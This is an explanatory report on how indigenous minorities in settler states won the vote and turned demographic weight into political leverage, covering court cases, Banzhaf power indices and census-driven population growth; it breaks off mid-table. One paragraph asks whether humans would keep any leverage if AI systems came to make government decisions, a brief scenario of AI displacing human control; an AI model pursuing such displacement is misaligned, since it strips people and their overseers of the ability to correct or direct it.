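# Indigenous voting power and demographic weight as political leverage, and whether humans would keep a counterpart under AI-run decision-making

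## How a minority's votes become influence

Indigenous peoples are those who lived in a country before settlers founded the state that now governs it, and their descendants. In the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the settlers' descendants and later immigrants far outnumber them. Māori make up more than a sixth of New Zealanders, but in the other three countries the indigenous share is around 5 per cent or less. Groups this small cannot win a national vote on their own, but governments have at times changed policy to gain or keep their support.

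A minority's votes become influence in several steps. Its members need the right to vote, and then they have to enrol and turn out, which determines their share of the votes cast. That share matters to a politician mainly when it is pivotal, meaning that a different choice by the group would change who wins or whether a measure passes. A pivotal group can bargain with a party, which promises a law or a budget in return for votes at an election or support in parliament. The government then has to carry out the promise, which may take longer than the party stays in office. The process can fail at any step, and a people can have the right to vote for generations without ever being able to bargain.

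### Peoples, treaties and reservations

A group's size depends partly on who legally belongs to it. According to the federal Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Frequently Asked Questions*, people receive federal rights and services as Indians because they belong to a recognised tribe, and ancestry alone is not enough. *The Federal Recognition of Tribes*, from the Congressional Research Service, counts 575 such tribes in the United States, and tribes generally set their own conditions of membership. Tribal rolls held just under 2 million people in 2005, while the Census Bureau put the number of American Indians and Alaska Natives at 4.5 million in 2007, including people of more than one race.

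Canada's constitution recognises First Nations (still termed "Indians" in the text), Inuit, and Métis, a people of mixed indigenous and European origin. Australian governments generally ask that a person be of Aboriginal or Torres Strait Islander descent, identify as such, and be accepted by the community. New Zealand's electoral law has the simplest definition, under which a Māori is a person of the Māori race or any descendant of one.

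A treaty here means an agreement between an indigenous nation and the settlers' government, often about land. The United States Senate ratified 370 treaties between 1778 and 1871, when Congress ended the practice, and negotiators drew up at least 45 more that it never ratified. Some treaties, statutes and presidential orders created reservations, which the federal government holds in trust as permanent homelands for tribes. The United States has about 326 reservations today, ranging from the Navajo Nation's 16 million acres to a 1.32-acre plot in California that contains a tribal cemetery. Canada calls its equivalents reserves. New Zealand has one founding agreement, the Treaty of Waitangi, which the British Crown and Māori chiefs signed in 1840. Britain made no treaty when it claimed Australia. The first treaty between any Australian government and indigenous people came in November 2025,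 in Victoria, as the Australian Human Rights Institute's *The new Victorian government has vowed to repeal the First Nations Treaty* recounts.

Treaties give a small people claims that do not depend on winning elections. American courts treat the federal government's duty to protect tribal lands and treaty rights as legally enforceable. But Congress has plenary power over Indian affairs, and later statutes have superseded some treaty commitments, so a tribe with a good treaty still has reason to care who sits in Congress. Reservations also concentrate voters, which helps a small group wherever elections are held by district.

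### From population to margin

In a hypothetical state of 2 million people, 120,000, or 6 per cent, are indigenous. Of these, 80,000 are old enough to vote, 60,000 enrol and 40,000 turn out. Everyone else casts 960,000 votes, so the group makes up 6 per cent of the population but casts only 4 per cent of the votes. "Demographic weight" can refer to either share, but only the share of votes counts in an election, and it can be much smaller than the share of population when a group is young and has low enrolment.

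Now let *s* be the group's share of all votes cast. A fraction *p* of the group votes for candidate A and the rest, 1 − *p*, for candidate B. The group's votes add *sp* to A's share and *s*(1 − *p*) to B's, and the difference between these is what the group contributes to A's lead:

*sp* − *s*(1 − *p*) = *s*(2*p* − 1)

In the invented state, *s* is 0.04. If the group splits 80 to 20 for A, *p* is 0.8 and the contribution is 0.04 × 0.6 = 0.024, which is 2.4 percentage points or 24,000 votes. If everyone else prefers B by 487,000 to 473,000, the group's contribution exceeds B's lead of 14,000, and A wins by 10,000.

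The group's effect on the margin in this example depends mostly on *p*. Had the same 40,000 people split 55 to 45, they would have moved the margin by only 4,000 and B would have won. At 50 to 50, they would not have moved it at all, however many of them voted. A bloc vote, in which most of a group backs the same side, therefore matters a great deal to a small people. Size and turnout also matter, but *Measuring the Contribution of Voting Blocs to Election Outcomes*, by Grimmer, Marble and Tanigawa-Lau, describes how analysts often overlook them and consider only how strongly a group leans towards a candidate.

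The same arithmetic applies when a law keeps people from voting. Grimmer and Hersh (2024), in *How Election Rules Affect Who Wins*, imagine a law that deters 1,200 people from voting in a state with a million eligible voters. If those people would have split 60 to 40, the law shifts the margin by 240 votes, which almost never changes a result. They conclude that most modern American election laws have little effect on who wins, and that the laws to worry about are those that sharply reduce turnout in a large, politically uniform group. An indigenous bloc may well be uniform enough, but it is less often large enough, except in local contests.

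The figure of 24,000 compares the actual result with one in which the whole group stayed home. If its members had instead reversed their preference and split 20 to 80, the margin would have moved by 48,000. Because A won by 10,000, any other group that gave A a net 10,000 votes or more could also be said to have "decided" the election. Joe Biden won Arizona in 2020 by under 12,000 votes, and a writer in The Conversation concluded that he could not have won the state without Navajo voters. That can also be true of several other groups.

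### Pivotal parties and the Banzhaf index

When no party has a majority in parliament, parties have to combine, and the Banzhaf index measures how often each one is pivotal. Brooks, Šarčević and Volić (2022), in *Weighted simple games and the topology of simplicial complexes*, call a party critical to a coalition if the coalition wins with it and loses without it. A party's Banzhaf index is the number of winning coalitions in which it is critical, divided by the sum of those numbers for all parties. The geneticist Lionel Penrose devised the measure in 1946. John Banzhaf, an American lawyer, reinvented it in 1965 to attack the weighted voting on a county board in New York, where by his calculation three of the six members had no power.

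Consider a parliament of 100 seats, in which 51 votes pass a bill, with blocs of 48, 45 and 7.

| Blocs voting together | Seats | Critical blocs |
|---|---|---|
| 48 and 45 | 93 | both |
| 48 and 7 | 55 | both |
| 45 and 7 | 52 | both |
| all three | 100 | none |

Each of the three blocs is critical twice, so each holds a third of the power, and the bloc of 7 has as much as the bloc of 48. If three seats move from the second bloc to the first, the parliament splits 51, 42 and 7. The largest bloc then has a majority on its own, so its index is 1 and the other two have 0. The smallest bloc has the same seats and voters as before, but it has lost its leverage because seats moved between the other two.

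More seats do not guarantee more power either. *Weighted voting* (2020), a set of teaching slides from the Institute for Mathematics and Democracy, describes a 100-seat parliament with three parties of 26 seats and one of 22. Any two of the larger parties make a majority. The party of 22 cannot make one with any single partner and adds nothing once two of the others have joined, so its 22 seats give it less power than 7 seats give in the parliament above.

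The basic index treats every coalition as equally likely, but real parties may refuse to work together. Brooks and her co-authors recalculated it for the Bosnian parliament elected in 2018 after ruling out pairs of parties that would not work together. Two parties had each scored 0.115 on the basic index. One was in two of the excluded pairs and rose to 0.194, while the other was in four, all with fairly large parties, and fell to zero.

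The party of 7 loses surprisingly little power on the index if it will never support the bloc of 45. Excluding the coalitions that contain both reduces its share of power from a third to a quarter, and the bloc's share falls by the same amount. *Towards a Switching-Algebraic Theory of Weighted Voting Systems* (2023) likewise finds that both sides to a refusal lose power. If the two big blocs would never combine anyway, the small party loses no power on the index by refusing.

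In a negotiation, a party with only one possible partner loses most of its pivotal value, even though it remains as critical as before on paper. It can't collect an offer from each side and take the better one, as a party that can go either way would. It has to accept anything better than a government of its opponents or a fresh election, and its partner knows this. It can still bring the government down, but its own voters might be the first to suffer.

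Voters can get into the same position, and here the two calculations conflict. When *p* is close to 1, a bloc is worth a great many votes to the party it supports. But if *p* stays there at every election, that party has little reason to offer the group anything in return, and the other party has little reason to seek its votes. The group's main remaining threat is then to stay at home. In the invented state that threat is worth a considerable 24,000 votes, but carrying it out would let B win the election.

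### A seat, a deciding vote and a policy

Having a representative, being pivotal and getting the policy are different things, though accounts of minority politics often treat them as one. New Zealand shows that a minority can have representatives without being pivotal. From 1867 until the 1990s, Māori had four reserved seats in parliament. *Māori Representation in a Shrunken Parliament* (Christoffel, 2018) shows that for nearly 50 years, starting in the 1890s, this was roughly what their share of the population called for. Yet Christoffel also writes that Māori votes, confined to those four seats, "could often be safely ignored".

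Preliminary results from New Zealand's 2026 election showed that 36 members of the incoming parliament, about 27 per cent, were of Māori descent (Rātana, 2026, *Meet the nine new Māori MPs entering parliament*). The final count gave the three governing parties 65 of 130 seats, one short of a majority. Te Pāti Māori, which campaigns for Māori interests and had five seats, could have supplied the missing vote, as could Opportunity, a party new to parliament with seven. But MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, counted Te Pāti Māori with the opposition and treated Opportunity as the party whose support the government needed. Conversely, a group with no members in the legislature can tip a close presidential race.

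A law may pass well before people can use the services it provides for. The Lumbee of North Carolina, a tribe of 55,000, won full federal recognition in December 2025 when Congress included it in the annual military spending package, according to OPB's *North Carolina’s Lumbee Tribe receives full federal recognition after 137-year effort* (2025). The government still has to verify the tribe's roll, and the law generally delays services until the third fiscal year after it passed, according to the Bureau of Indian Affairs' *Indian Entities Recognized by and Eligible To Receive Services* (2026). It is hard to say how much Lumbee votes contributed to recognition. President Trump had issued a memorandum on it in January 2025, and he may have had an electoral motive, but that would be difficult to prove.

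Governments can also take a policy back. Victoria's treaty, an agreement between the state government and the First Peoples' Assembly, which represents Aboriginal Victorians, followed nearly a decade of preparatory work. An accompanying act made the assembly part of a new institution, Gellung Warl, that also monitors the government's performance. The treaty's legal force comes from ordinary legislation. Within about a year of the signing, Victoria had a new premier, Jess Wilson, who had promised to repeal it. *New Vic Premier removes Indigenous flags from briefing room* (Brennan, 2026) reported on 1 December that Wilson had confirmed the plan. Aboriginal people are about one in a hundred Victorians, so they have had little voting weight to use in winning or defending the treaty.

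If AI systems came to make the decisions elected governments make now, humans in general might be in a similar position, still voting but rarely able to decide the outcome or make anyone carry out what they voted for. Would they have anything like the leverage that indigenous minorities have sometimes had, even if the state no longer needed their labour, taxes or military service?

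## How indigenous peoples got the vote

Most indigenous people in the United States, Canada and Australia could not count on being able to vote until sometime between the 1940s and 1960s, decades after most white women. Māori men had seats in New Zealand's parliament from 1867. The obstacles varied in the other three countries. American courts long treated tribal members as belonging to other nations, Canadian governments required them to give up their legal status as Indians first, and Australia's parliament excluded them by race. This report uses "Indian" in the legal sense it had in American and Canadian law.

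### The United States

In April 1880 John Elk, a Winnebago man who had left his tribe and moved to Omaha, Nebraska, tried to register for a city election. The registrar, Charles Wilkins, refused because Elk was an Indian. Elk sued under the Fourteenth Amendment, which makes citizens of people born in the United States "and subject to the jurisdiction thereof". The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against him by seven votes to two in *Elk v. Wilkins* in November 1884. Justice Gray reasoned that a tribal member owed allegiance to the tribe at birth, much as a foreign ambassador's child owes it to another state. Elk was therefore not a citizen by birth, and he could not become one by leaving his tribe unless the United States accepted him through a treaty or a statute.

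Congress first granted Indians citizenship piecemeal, for example by offering it in 1887 to those who took individual plots of land. By 1924 about two-thirds of Indians were citizens, and Race, Racism and the Law's *The Citizenship Act of 1924* puts the remainder at 125,000. On 2 June that year, the U.S. Congress (1924) made them all citizens through the one-sentence Indian Citizenship Act, without requiring their consent. A proviso kept citizenship from affecting "the right of any Indian to tribal or other property".

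Citizenship did not bring the vote, because the states decided who could vote. The Fifteenth Amendment forbade them to exclude citizens by race, so they found other grounds. *Hidden Citizens* (Mccoy, 2016) describes a 1936 federal study that found seven states denying Indians the vote. New Mexico barred "Indians not taxed", Utah's law treated people on reservations as non-residents, and officials in North Carolina used a literacy test. One official told a Cherokee with a master's degree that he could not read or write to the official's satisfaction.

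Arizona's constitution denied the vote to anyone "under guardianship". U.S. Chief Justice John Marshall had written in 1831 that the tribes' relation to the United States "resembles that of a ward to his guardian". When two Pima men, Peter Porter and Rudolph Johnson, tried to vote in 1928, the state's supreme court took Marshall's comparison literally and ruled against them. Arizona's chief justice dissented, pointing out that Marshall had written only that the relation resembled guardianship.

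The Arizona Supreme Court reversed itself in *Harrison v. Laveen* on 15 July 1948, after Frank Harrison and Harry Austin tried to register to vote from the Fort McDowell reservation. Justice Levi Udall noted that Porter had sued in his own name, which a person under guardianship could not have done. The federal government also told the court that it was not the men's guardian. Less than three weeks later, a federal court struck down New Mexico's rule in a suit by Miguel Trujillo, a teacher from Isleta Pueblo and former Marine sergeant. The judges held that the rule discriminated by race because New Mexico let other people vote without paying any tax.

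Utah was the last state to give up its ban on voting by reservation residents. *Utah and Native American Voting Rights* (Robinson, 2019) recounts that the state's attorney general allowed them to vote in 1940 and a successor stopped them again in 1956. Preston Allen, of the Uintah and Ouray reservation, sued and lost unanimously in Utah's supreme court. He appealed to the U.S. Supreme Court, which took the case. Utah's legislators were advised that they would lose, so they repealed the ban early in 1957. In *Allen v. Merrell* (1957), the U.S. Supreme Court then set aside the Utah judgment because nothing was left to decide, and it never ruled on the ban itself.

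Literacy tests outlasted these bans. In Arizona they ended in 1970, according to ITCA (2026), an association of the state's tribes. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 had suspended such tests in places with a record of low registration or turnout, and Congress extended the suspension to the whole country five years later. In 1975 Congress also required election officials in many areas to help voters in Native languages, with spoken help where a language had no traditional written form. Tribal groups still had to challenge many local rules in court. Guerin, in *Native American Voters Shape 2020 Election Despite Modern Voting Obstacles*, counts 74 suits by these groups since the 1965 act, of which they won 68 outright and lost four.

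### Canada

From 1857, "enfranchisement" in Canadian law meant that a man gave up his Indian status, along with his treaty rights and his right to live on a reserve, and gained the civil rights of other British subjects. He could then vote if he met the ordinary qualifications, such as owning property. His wife and children lost their status with him, according to Elections Canada's *First Nations Peoples and the Right to Vote Case Study*.

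Only 102 people chose this between 1867 and 1920, according to the reference publisher EBSCO. Parliament also tried compulsion. Under the Indian Act of 1876, anyone who took a university degree or became a doctor, lawyer or clergyman automatically lost Indian status, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Indigenous Suffrage*, though Elections Canada dates this rule to the 1890s. A 1920 amendment let the head of Indian Affairs enfranchise people, in this Canadian sense, against their will. His department threatened to do so to Frederick Loft, the founder of the League of Indians of Canada, whose demands included the right to vote while keeping Indian status.

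In 1922, Parliament repealed the government's power to enfranchise people without their consent, but later restored it, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Indigenous Women and the Franchise*. By Elections Canada's count, the government enfranchised more than 5,000 people this way in the 1920s.

In 1885, Conservative prime minister John A. Macdonald's Electoral Franchise Act let Indian men in eastern Canada who met a property test vote without giving up their status. The idea met a hostile reception. One MP said that an Indian knew no more of politics than a two-year-old, and the Canadian Museum of History notes a wider belief that white politicians would dupe such voters. But according to *Reconstituting Canada*, a legal history of the period, these voters were crucial to the outcome of three close federal elections. A Liberal government took the vote away in 1898, partly because it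 feared that Indians would vote Conservative.

In 1948, a parliamentary committee recommended restoring the vote without conditions. In 1950, a minister sent his colleagues a list of the districts with substantial Indian populations. C. D. Howe, the trade minister, worried that people on reserves near his Port Arthur seat might tip the result to the Co-operative Commonwealth Federation, a left-wing party, and the cabinet dropped the plan. Inuit gained the right to vote that year, but most had no ballot box within reach until 1962.

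The unconditional vote came under the next Conservative prime minister, John Diefenbaker. The House of Commons agreed to it almost unanimously on 10 March 1960 (Mulroney Institute, *Indigenous Voting Rights*), and the bill received royal assent on 31 March. James Gladstone, a Kainai man whom Diefenbaker had appointed to the Senate, took the bill through the Senate. Until then, Gladstone could not vote in an election, even though he could vote on legislation as a senator (Diefenbaker Canada Centre, *Early Exposure*).

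### Australia

Australia's Commonwealth Franchise Act of 1902 gave white women the federal vote and denied it to "aboriginal natives" of Australia, Asia, Africa and the Pacific islands, except New Zealand. A Māori living in Sydney could therefore vote for the Australian parliament when most Aboriginal people could not. The constitution protected some people who could already vote in their state, but officials read that protection narrowly. The exclusion had become more explicitly racial over time. Dubé (2021), in *L’octroi du droit de vote universel autochtone aux élections fédérales*, notes that property rules had originally kept Aboriginal people from voting, and that officials had not applied them strictly.

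In 1949 Australia's Parliament gave the federal vote to Aboriginal people who had served in the armed forces or could vote in their own state. That still left out most Aboriginal people in Queensland, Western Australia and the Northern Territory. Parliament extended the federal vote to all Aboriginal people in 1962, and in 1965 Queensland became the last state to let them vote in state elections. Enrolment remained optional for Aboriginal people until 1984, though it was compulsory for everyone else. The 1967 referendum, which many Australians associate with the vote, concerned the census and Parliament's power to make laws for Aboriginal people.

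### Why majorities gave way

War service is a popular explanation, and a good deal of evidence supports it. Ralph Anderson, a Navajo soldier, wrote home in 1943 to ask why the army could draft Indians who were not allowed to vote. Navajo veterans took the same complaint to Congress in 1946. In 1947, President Truman's civil rights committee reported that protests had gained force as veterans came home. Harrison and Trujillo were both veterans.

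The judges, however, did not base their decisions on military service. Udall wrote that neither military service nor paying taxes had any bearing on Harrison's right to vote, because Arizona law required neither of a voter. The New Mexico judge mentioned the war but called it "perhaps not pertinent". Military service is an even weaker explanation for Canada. Its parliament gave Indian soldiers the vote in 1917, but only until they left the forces, and did not extend the vote to Indians generally until fifteen years after the Second World War ended. Service gave campaigners an argument that was embarrassing to answer, which probably carried a lot of weight with a sympathetic judge but less with a cabinet.

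Assimilation is another possible explanation, but it cannot explain why governments extended the vote when they did, because the same goal could justify either granting or refusing it. Governments wanted indigenous people to merge into the settler population, and voting was part of the life they were supposed to adopt. Yet Utah's judges argued in 1956 that the state could go on excluding reservation Indians because they were not yet integrated. For decades, Canadian officials encouraged Indians to become "civilised" but, as Dubé describes, almost never found them civilised enough.

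Concern about reputation abroad fits the timing better. The main legal barriers fell in three countries between 1948 and 1962, when governments that had fought Nazi Germany were competing with the Soviet Union for the respect of newly independent states. Bronitsky, in *Pueblo People Win the Right to Vote*, notes that it had become awkward for the United States to condemn communist governments while denying some of its own citizens equality because of their race. In Canada, Dubé concluded from the parliamentary debates of March 1960 that the government acted mainly to bring its practice into line with its liberal language. Diefenbaker was drafting a bill of rights at the time, and excluding Indians from it would have been hard to justify.

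Pressure from indigenous campaigners mattered much more in some places than in others. In the American Southwest it was decisive. Indigenous plaintiffs brought the cases, with help from lawyers such as Felix Cohen, and the National Congress of American Indians filed a brief in Arizona. Judges overruled the majority there, so it is a little misleading to say that the majority gave way. In 1949 New Mexico's legislature passed a bill to exclude people without "fixed abodes" who were outside the state's civil and criminal law, and it failed only because the governor declined to sign it after many protests. In Canada, by contrast, the lawyer and writer Ruth Gorman thought that almost no organised indigenous movement had pressed firmly for the federal vote in the 1950s. Many activists feared that they would lose their status if they asked for it.

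The remaining explanation is that majorities were willing to be generous because the new voters were too few to threaten anyone. This seems right at the national level, and it helps explain why the Canadian vote of 1960 was nearly unanimous. But politicians behaved differently where indigenous voters were numerous enough to affect elections. *Status as a Minority* observes that the last two states refusing Indians the vote in 1947, Arizona and New Mexico, both had large Indian populations. Udall's opinion puts Indians at 11.5 per cent of Arizona's population. Utah's judges openly worried that reservation voters might gain control of a county's government and its spending.

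Bronitsky reports that about 20,000 Indians stood to gain the vote in New Mexico, where the ruling party's margin was 8,000 votes. If they had split 80 to 20 against the ruling party, two-thirds of them would have had to turn out to cancel its lead. That was a high turnout to expect in a first election, but the party still had reason to worry.

Canada's parties made similar calculations in 1898 and 1950. Even Diefenbaker was cautious, and sent Joseph Dreaver, a chief and army veteran, around the Saskatchewan reserves. Dreaver was officially there to explain a committee's findings, but his real task was to find out how much support the rival New Democratic Party had. So indigenous people's small numbers made the vote easier to win nationally, but where their votes could have changed a result, resistance usually came from politicians who could lose their seats.

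### The threat of revolt, and Bolivia

Economists have a well-known theory of why elites share the vote at all, which Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, built on the history of nineteenth-century Europe. In their model a rich elite governs a poor majority, which makes up a fraction λ of the population. The poor can revolt at any time and seize the country's capital, but the fighting destroys part of it and only a fraction μ survives. If total income was *AH* before the revolt, each poor person would then receive

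μ*AH*/λ

in every later period. Usually μ is zero and revolt is pointless. With probability *q*, a crisis such as a war or a depression raises μ enough to make revolt worthwhile.

The elite can respond to a crisis by taxing itself and paying the poor, but everyone knows the payments will stop when the crisis passes. If crises are rare (*q* is low), the poor expect too little from such payments to call off a revolt, so the elite has to extend the vote. The poor majority then sets taxes, which makes the promise of continued redistribution believable. If crises are frequent, the elite will have to keep paying anyway, so payments alone can prevent a revolt. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany, with the strongest socialist party in Europe, got a welfare state before it got democracy. Aidt (2015) found separate evidence for the theory in Britain, where voters who had seen the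 "Swing" riots at first hand were more likely to support pro-reform candidates in 1831.

The indigenous cases look very different. Settler governments had defeated armed resistance well before 1924, let alone 1948 or 1962, so *q* was effectively zero. In the model, an elite that never faces a threat neither redistributes income nor shares the vote. The one case with a recent uprising also contradicts the model's prediction. After Métis and First Nations fighters rose in the Canadian North-West in 1885, Macdonald cut the western Indians out of his bill. The small size of the indigenous populations is another problem for the theory. Acemoglu and Robinson note that giving the vote to only part of the poor has no value as a commitment unless the poor become the majority of voters. Adding a few per cent of the population to an electorate that already included most adults would not change who set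 the taxes.

Acemoglu and Robinson never claimed that every extension of the vote came from fear. They attributed British women's suffrage mostly to changing values, because they thought it had no major consequences for redistribution between rich and poor. One could say the same of giving the vote to a small indigenous minority. These cases therefore probably lie outside the theory rather than refute it, and the explanation has to come from values, courts and party interest. Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that party competition explains the British reforms, but it accounts rather well for Canada's refusals to give indigenous people the vote.

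Bolivia is much closer to the situation they had in mind. Indigenous people were a majority there, and a literacy requirement kept nearly all of them from voting. In 1951 the candidate of the Revolutionary Nationalist Movement (MNR), a reformist party, came first in a presidential election, but the army blocked the party from taking office. In April 1952 the MNR's supporters, including armed miners, defeated the army in three days of fighting. The new government abolished the literacy requirement in July, and the electorate grew from about 200,000 to nearly a million by the next presidential election, in 1956. Meanwhile peasants seized estates, and a 1953 land reform gave many of them legal title to the land.

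Bolivia does not match the model exactly. Its old elite refused to give up power, rather than extending the vote to prevent a revolution, and the revolutionaries extended the vote after they won. They also had a party motive, since rural voters could keep them in office. Still, Bolivia's new voters were numerous enough to decide national elections and had shown that they could take land by force, and a large redistribution of land followed almost at once. In the settler states of the United States, Canada and Australia, the vote came without any comparable transfer of land. But even in Bolivia, an indigenous majority did not guarantee control of the government, since the first president to identify as indigenous took office only in 2006.

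### Refusing the vote

Many of the people these laws concerned did not want the vote. The Haudenosaunee, or Iroquois Confederacy, whose six nations live on both sides of the border between the United States and Canada, have long regarded themselves as allies of both countries, not their subjects. When Congress declared all Indians citizens in 1924, Haudenosaunee leaders wrote to Washington to decline. Clinton Rickard, a Tuscarora chief who had served in the American army, objected that his people were already citizens of their own nations. In the same year, Canada replaced the traditional council at Six Nations, its largest Haudenosaunee reserve, with an elected one, and people there saw settler elections more as a way of removing their government than as a gift.

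Such views were common in Canada after the Second World War. Dubé reports that every indigenous community in Quebec that submitted a brief to the parliamentary committee of 1946–48 rejected the vote. Leaders there saw their exclusion partly as a privilege, because it marked them as separate nations. But indigenous people in Quebec had not always refused to vote. More than 200 Mohawks of Kahnawake, a Haudenosaunee community near Montreal, voted in an election in 1824.

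The argument from principle against voting is that electing a parliament concedes its right to govern you. Pamela Palmater, a Mi'kmaw lawyer, has developed a modern version. As PLEA's *Indigenous People and the Right to Vote* summarizes it, voting makes it harder for indigenous peoples to gain recognition as distinct nations and to negotiate treaties with Canada.

Zuni and other Pueblo leaders in New Mexico also had a practical objection to the vote, which they feared would bring state taxes and state control onto their reservations. Trujillo had tried and failed to unite the All Indian Pueblo Council behind the cause before he sued on his own. One Zuni man withdrew his registration under pressure from tribal authorities. The leaders' fear was reasonable, because A. M. Fernandez, a politician on the state's side, told the state supreme court that Indian suffrage would mean placing voting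 precincts inside the reservations and asserting state jurisdiction over voting there.

Later events support part of this. Indian suffrage did not in itself give New Mexico the power to tax reservation land. But in 1953 Congress adopted a policy of ending the tribes' special status, known as termination, on the grounds that Indians, as equal citizens, should live under the same laws as everyone else. Canada's government proposed to abolish Indian status on similar grounds in 1969, nine years after promising that Indians who voted could keep it, and withdrew the plan after indigenous leaders fought it. The refusers had been right that majorities might treat equal rights as a reason to end separate ones. It is much less clear that refusing to vote would have protected anyone, since Congress could have ended a tribe's status whether or not its members voted.

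An American tribal member can be a citizen of both the tribe and the United States, and the Indian Citizenship Act of 1924 explicitly protected tribal property. Refusing to vote withholds consent, but it does not take a reserve or reservation out of the government's reach. Gorman, who was not indigenous, made the practical case for voting in Canada. She thought that the Indian Affairs department would change only if forced to, and that this could happen only in the legislature, where Indians had no voice.

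The Haudenosaunee answer that nationhood has to be exercised to survive. They issue their own passports, with mixed success. In 2010 Britain refused to admit their lacrosse team on them, and the players missed the world championship. It is difficult to say how much recognition the Haudenosaunee have gained by not voting, or how much influence they have given up. Turnout on Canadian reserves came close to the national rate in 2015 and fell again in 2019. Elections Canada still says First Nations voters are divided over whether taking part goes against self-government.

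## Population recovery and what it adds to voting strength

Indigenous populations had been rising for decades when the last legal bans on indigenous voting ended in the 1950s and 1960s. Epidemics, war and the loss of land had earlier reduced them to a fraction of their former size, and around 1900 many settlers assumed that these peoples would die out. The lowest counts date from between the 1890s and the 1930s, and numbers have since grown more than tenfold in all four settler states. But the early and recent counts do not cover the same kinds of people, and some of the growth comes from people who changed their answer on the census.

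| People | Low point | Latest census |
|---|---|---|
| Māori | 42,113 in 1896, people of mainly Māori descent | 978,246 in 2023, anyone of Māori descent |
| American Indians and Alaska Natives | 237,196 in 1900, outside Alaska, as census takers judged them | 9.7 million in 2020, alone or with another race |
| Indigenous peoples in Canada | about 106,000 in 1911, people of Indian or Inuit origin | 1.81 million in 2021, people who identify as First Nations, Métis or Inuit |
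| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people | about 70,000 in the 1920s and early 1930s, official estimates | 812,728 in 2021, people who identify as either or both |

The *FAQ about Māori Population* on maorilanguage.info gives the Māori low point and an estimate of up to 100,000 Māori in 1769. In 1896 Māori were under 6 per cent of the population. Stats NZ's *2023 Census national data* counts 978,246 people of Māori descent, or 19.6 per cent of the population, and 887,493 who named Māori as an ethnic group. Descent is based on genealogy, while ethnicity is the group a person feels they belong to.

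The American figure is much less certain. Of the 9.7 million, only 3.7 million, or 1.1 per cent of the country, reported no other race. Neither number measures tribal membership. In Canada the indigenous share is 5 per cent. Australia's census found 3.2 per cent, which its statistics bureau raised to 3.8 per cent to account for people the census missed.

### Births, marriages and new answers

The recovery began when death rates fell. Survivors had some immunity to diseases such as measles, and public health work later reduced deaths further. In New Zealand, two Māori doctors, Māui Pōmare and Te Rangi Hīroa, led a campaign for clean water and sanitation in Māori villages in the early 1900s. Among American Indians, infant deaths fell from about 63 per 1,000 births in the mid-1950s to under 10 by the late 1990s.

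Birth rates stayed high long after death rates began to fall. Māori women were still having about six children each around 1960, but the average dropped below three before 1980. High fertility therefore explains much of the growth up to the 1970s, and the youth of the population since then, but less of the recent increase.

Intermarriage can enlarge a people even when its families are small. If 100 people marry within the group, they form 50 couples, and at two children each the next generation is again 100. If all of them marry outsiders, they form 100 couples and have 200 children of indigenous descent. Whether their descendants are counted as indigenous depends on the definition used. For much of the twentieth century, New Zealand's census defined Māori as people of half or more Māori origin, so the grandchildren of mixed couples could drop out of the count. A definition that includes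 anyone of Māori descent would still count them.

Changes to census questions had a large effect on the count of Indigenous people in the United States. From 1960 many Americans reported their own race instead of leaving it to a census taker. Between 1970 and 1980 the count of American Indians and Alaska Natives rose 72 per cent, from 827,000 to 1.42 million, which is more than births alone could produce. In 2000 people could report more than one race for the first time. The 2020 form gave people more room to describe their tribe or origin, up to 200 characters according to Indian Country Today's *US Census explains American Indian, Alaska Native numbers*.

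The count then nearly doubled, from 5.2 million in 2010 to 9.7 million in 2020. According to NICOA's *Census shows increase in Native population*, the number who reported no other race grew by 27.1 per cent, and the number who also reported another race grew by 160 per cent. The second group accounts for about four-fifths of the increase. The number who reported being both white and Native rose from 1.4 million to 4 million. According to a CNN report carried by KRDO, 2.9 million of the people counted in 2020 were also Hispanic, some of whom trace their origins to indigenous peoples of Latin America.

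If the 5.2 million had grown at about 1.4 per cent a year, the rate at which Māori births now exceed deaths, they would have reached only 6 million by 2020. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Profile America Facts For Features* gave an estimate of 6.9 million for 2019 and a projection of 10.1 million for 2060. The 2020 census count was already close to the 2060 projection. In *2020 Census Illuminates Racial and Ethnic Composition of the Country* (2021), the bureau advised caution in comparing the two censuses because it had changed both the questions and the coding of answers.

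People also change their answers when the form stays much the same. In *Dynamics of Race*, Liebler, Bhaskar and Rastogi (2014) linked the 2000 and 2010 census records of 3.1 million people recorded as American Indian or Alaska Native in at least one of the two censuses. They used survey answers from 188,131 of these people to study who changed. The published version, *Joining, Leaving, and Staying in the American Indian/Alaska Native Race Category* (2016), reports considerable change, especially among people who were Hispanic or gave more than one race. Those who gave a Native answer in both censuses were more likely to name a tribe and to live in a Native area.

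The linked records do not represent the whole country, and they predate the 2020 jump. About as many people joined the category as left it, so this turnover does not by itself explain the net growth between 2000 and 2010. It does mean that much of the population is not a fixed set of people. For comparison, a wider study by Liebler and other colleagues, summarised in N-IUSSP's *Think race and ethnicity are permanent*, linked over 160 million records of people of all races and found that 6.1 per cent had changed their answer.

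Canada and Australia show the same pattern to a lesser degree. The number of people identifying as Métis rose by 91 per cent between 1996 and 2006. From 1985, Canada also restored legal status to women who had lost it by marrying men without status, and more than 100,000 people gained status as a result. Australia's indigenous count grew by 25 per cent between 2016 and 2021, and its statistics bureau attributed less than half of the increase to births, deaths and migration.

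Recent Māori population growth has come much more from births than from migration or changes of identity. RNZ's *Māori population grows to 904,100* reports an increase of 12,900 in 2023, of which 12,600 came from births exceeding deaths and 300 from migration and changes of identity combined. Growth at that pace would add about 7 per cent in five years, but the census count of Māori ethnicity rose by 14.4 per cent between 2018 and 2023. Better counting probably accounts for some of the difference. Stats NZ acknowledged in *Estimated resident population 2023* (2025) that it had underestimated the Māori population in 2013.

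The effect of population growth on elections depends heavily on its source. Children add votes when they grow up and start voting, but adults who start to report Native ancestry were probably voting already. Suppose a group casts 1 per cent of all votes and splits them 80 to 20, which adds 0.6 percentage points to its candidate's lead. If people who cast another 1.6 per cent of all votes begin to identify with the group but still split their votes evenly, the group grows by 160 per cent while its contribution to the lead stays at 0.6 points.

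People who newly identify as Indigenous can add to the group's political weight if they come to vote as the rest of the group does, or if seats and funding are allocated using census counts. New Zealand, for example, uses census and electoral roll data to set the number of Māori electorates. But the rise in the US Native population count from 5.2 to 9.7 million is poor evidence that Native voting strength nearly doubled.

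### From a fifth of the people to a seventh of the votes

New Zealand publishes enough data to compare the size of a people's population with the number of votes they cast. The table uses the 2023 census and that year's general election, and counts people of Māori descent on either the Māori or the general roll.

| Stage | Māori descent | Everyone | Māori share |
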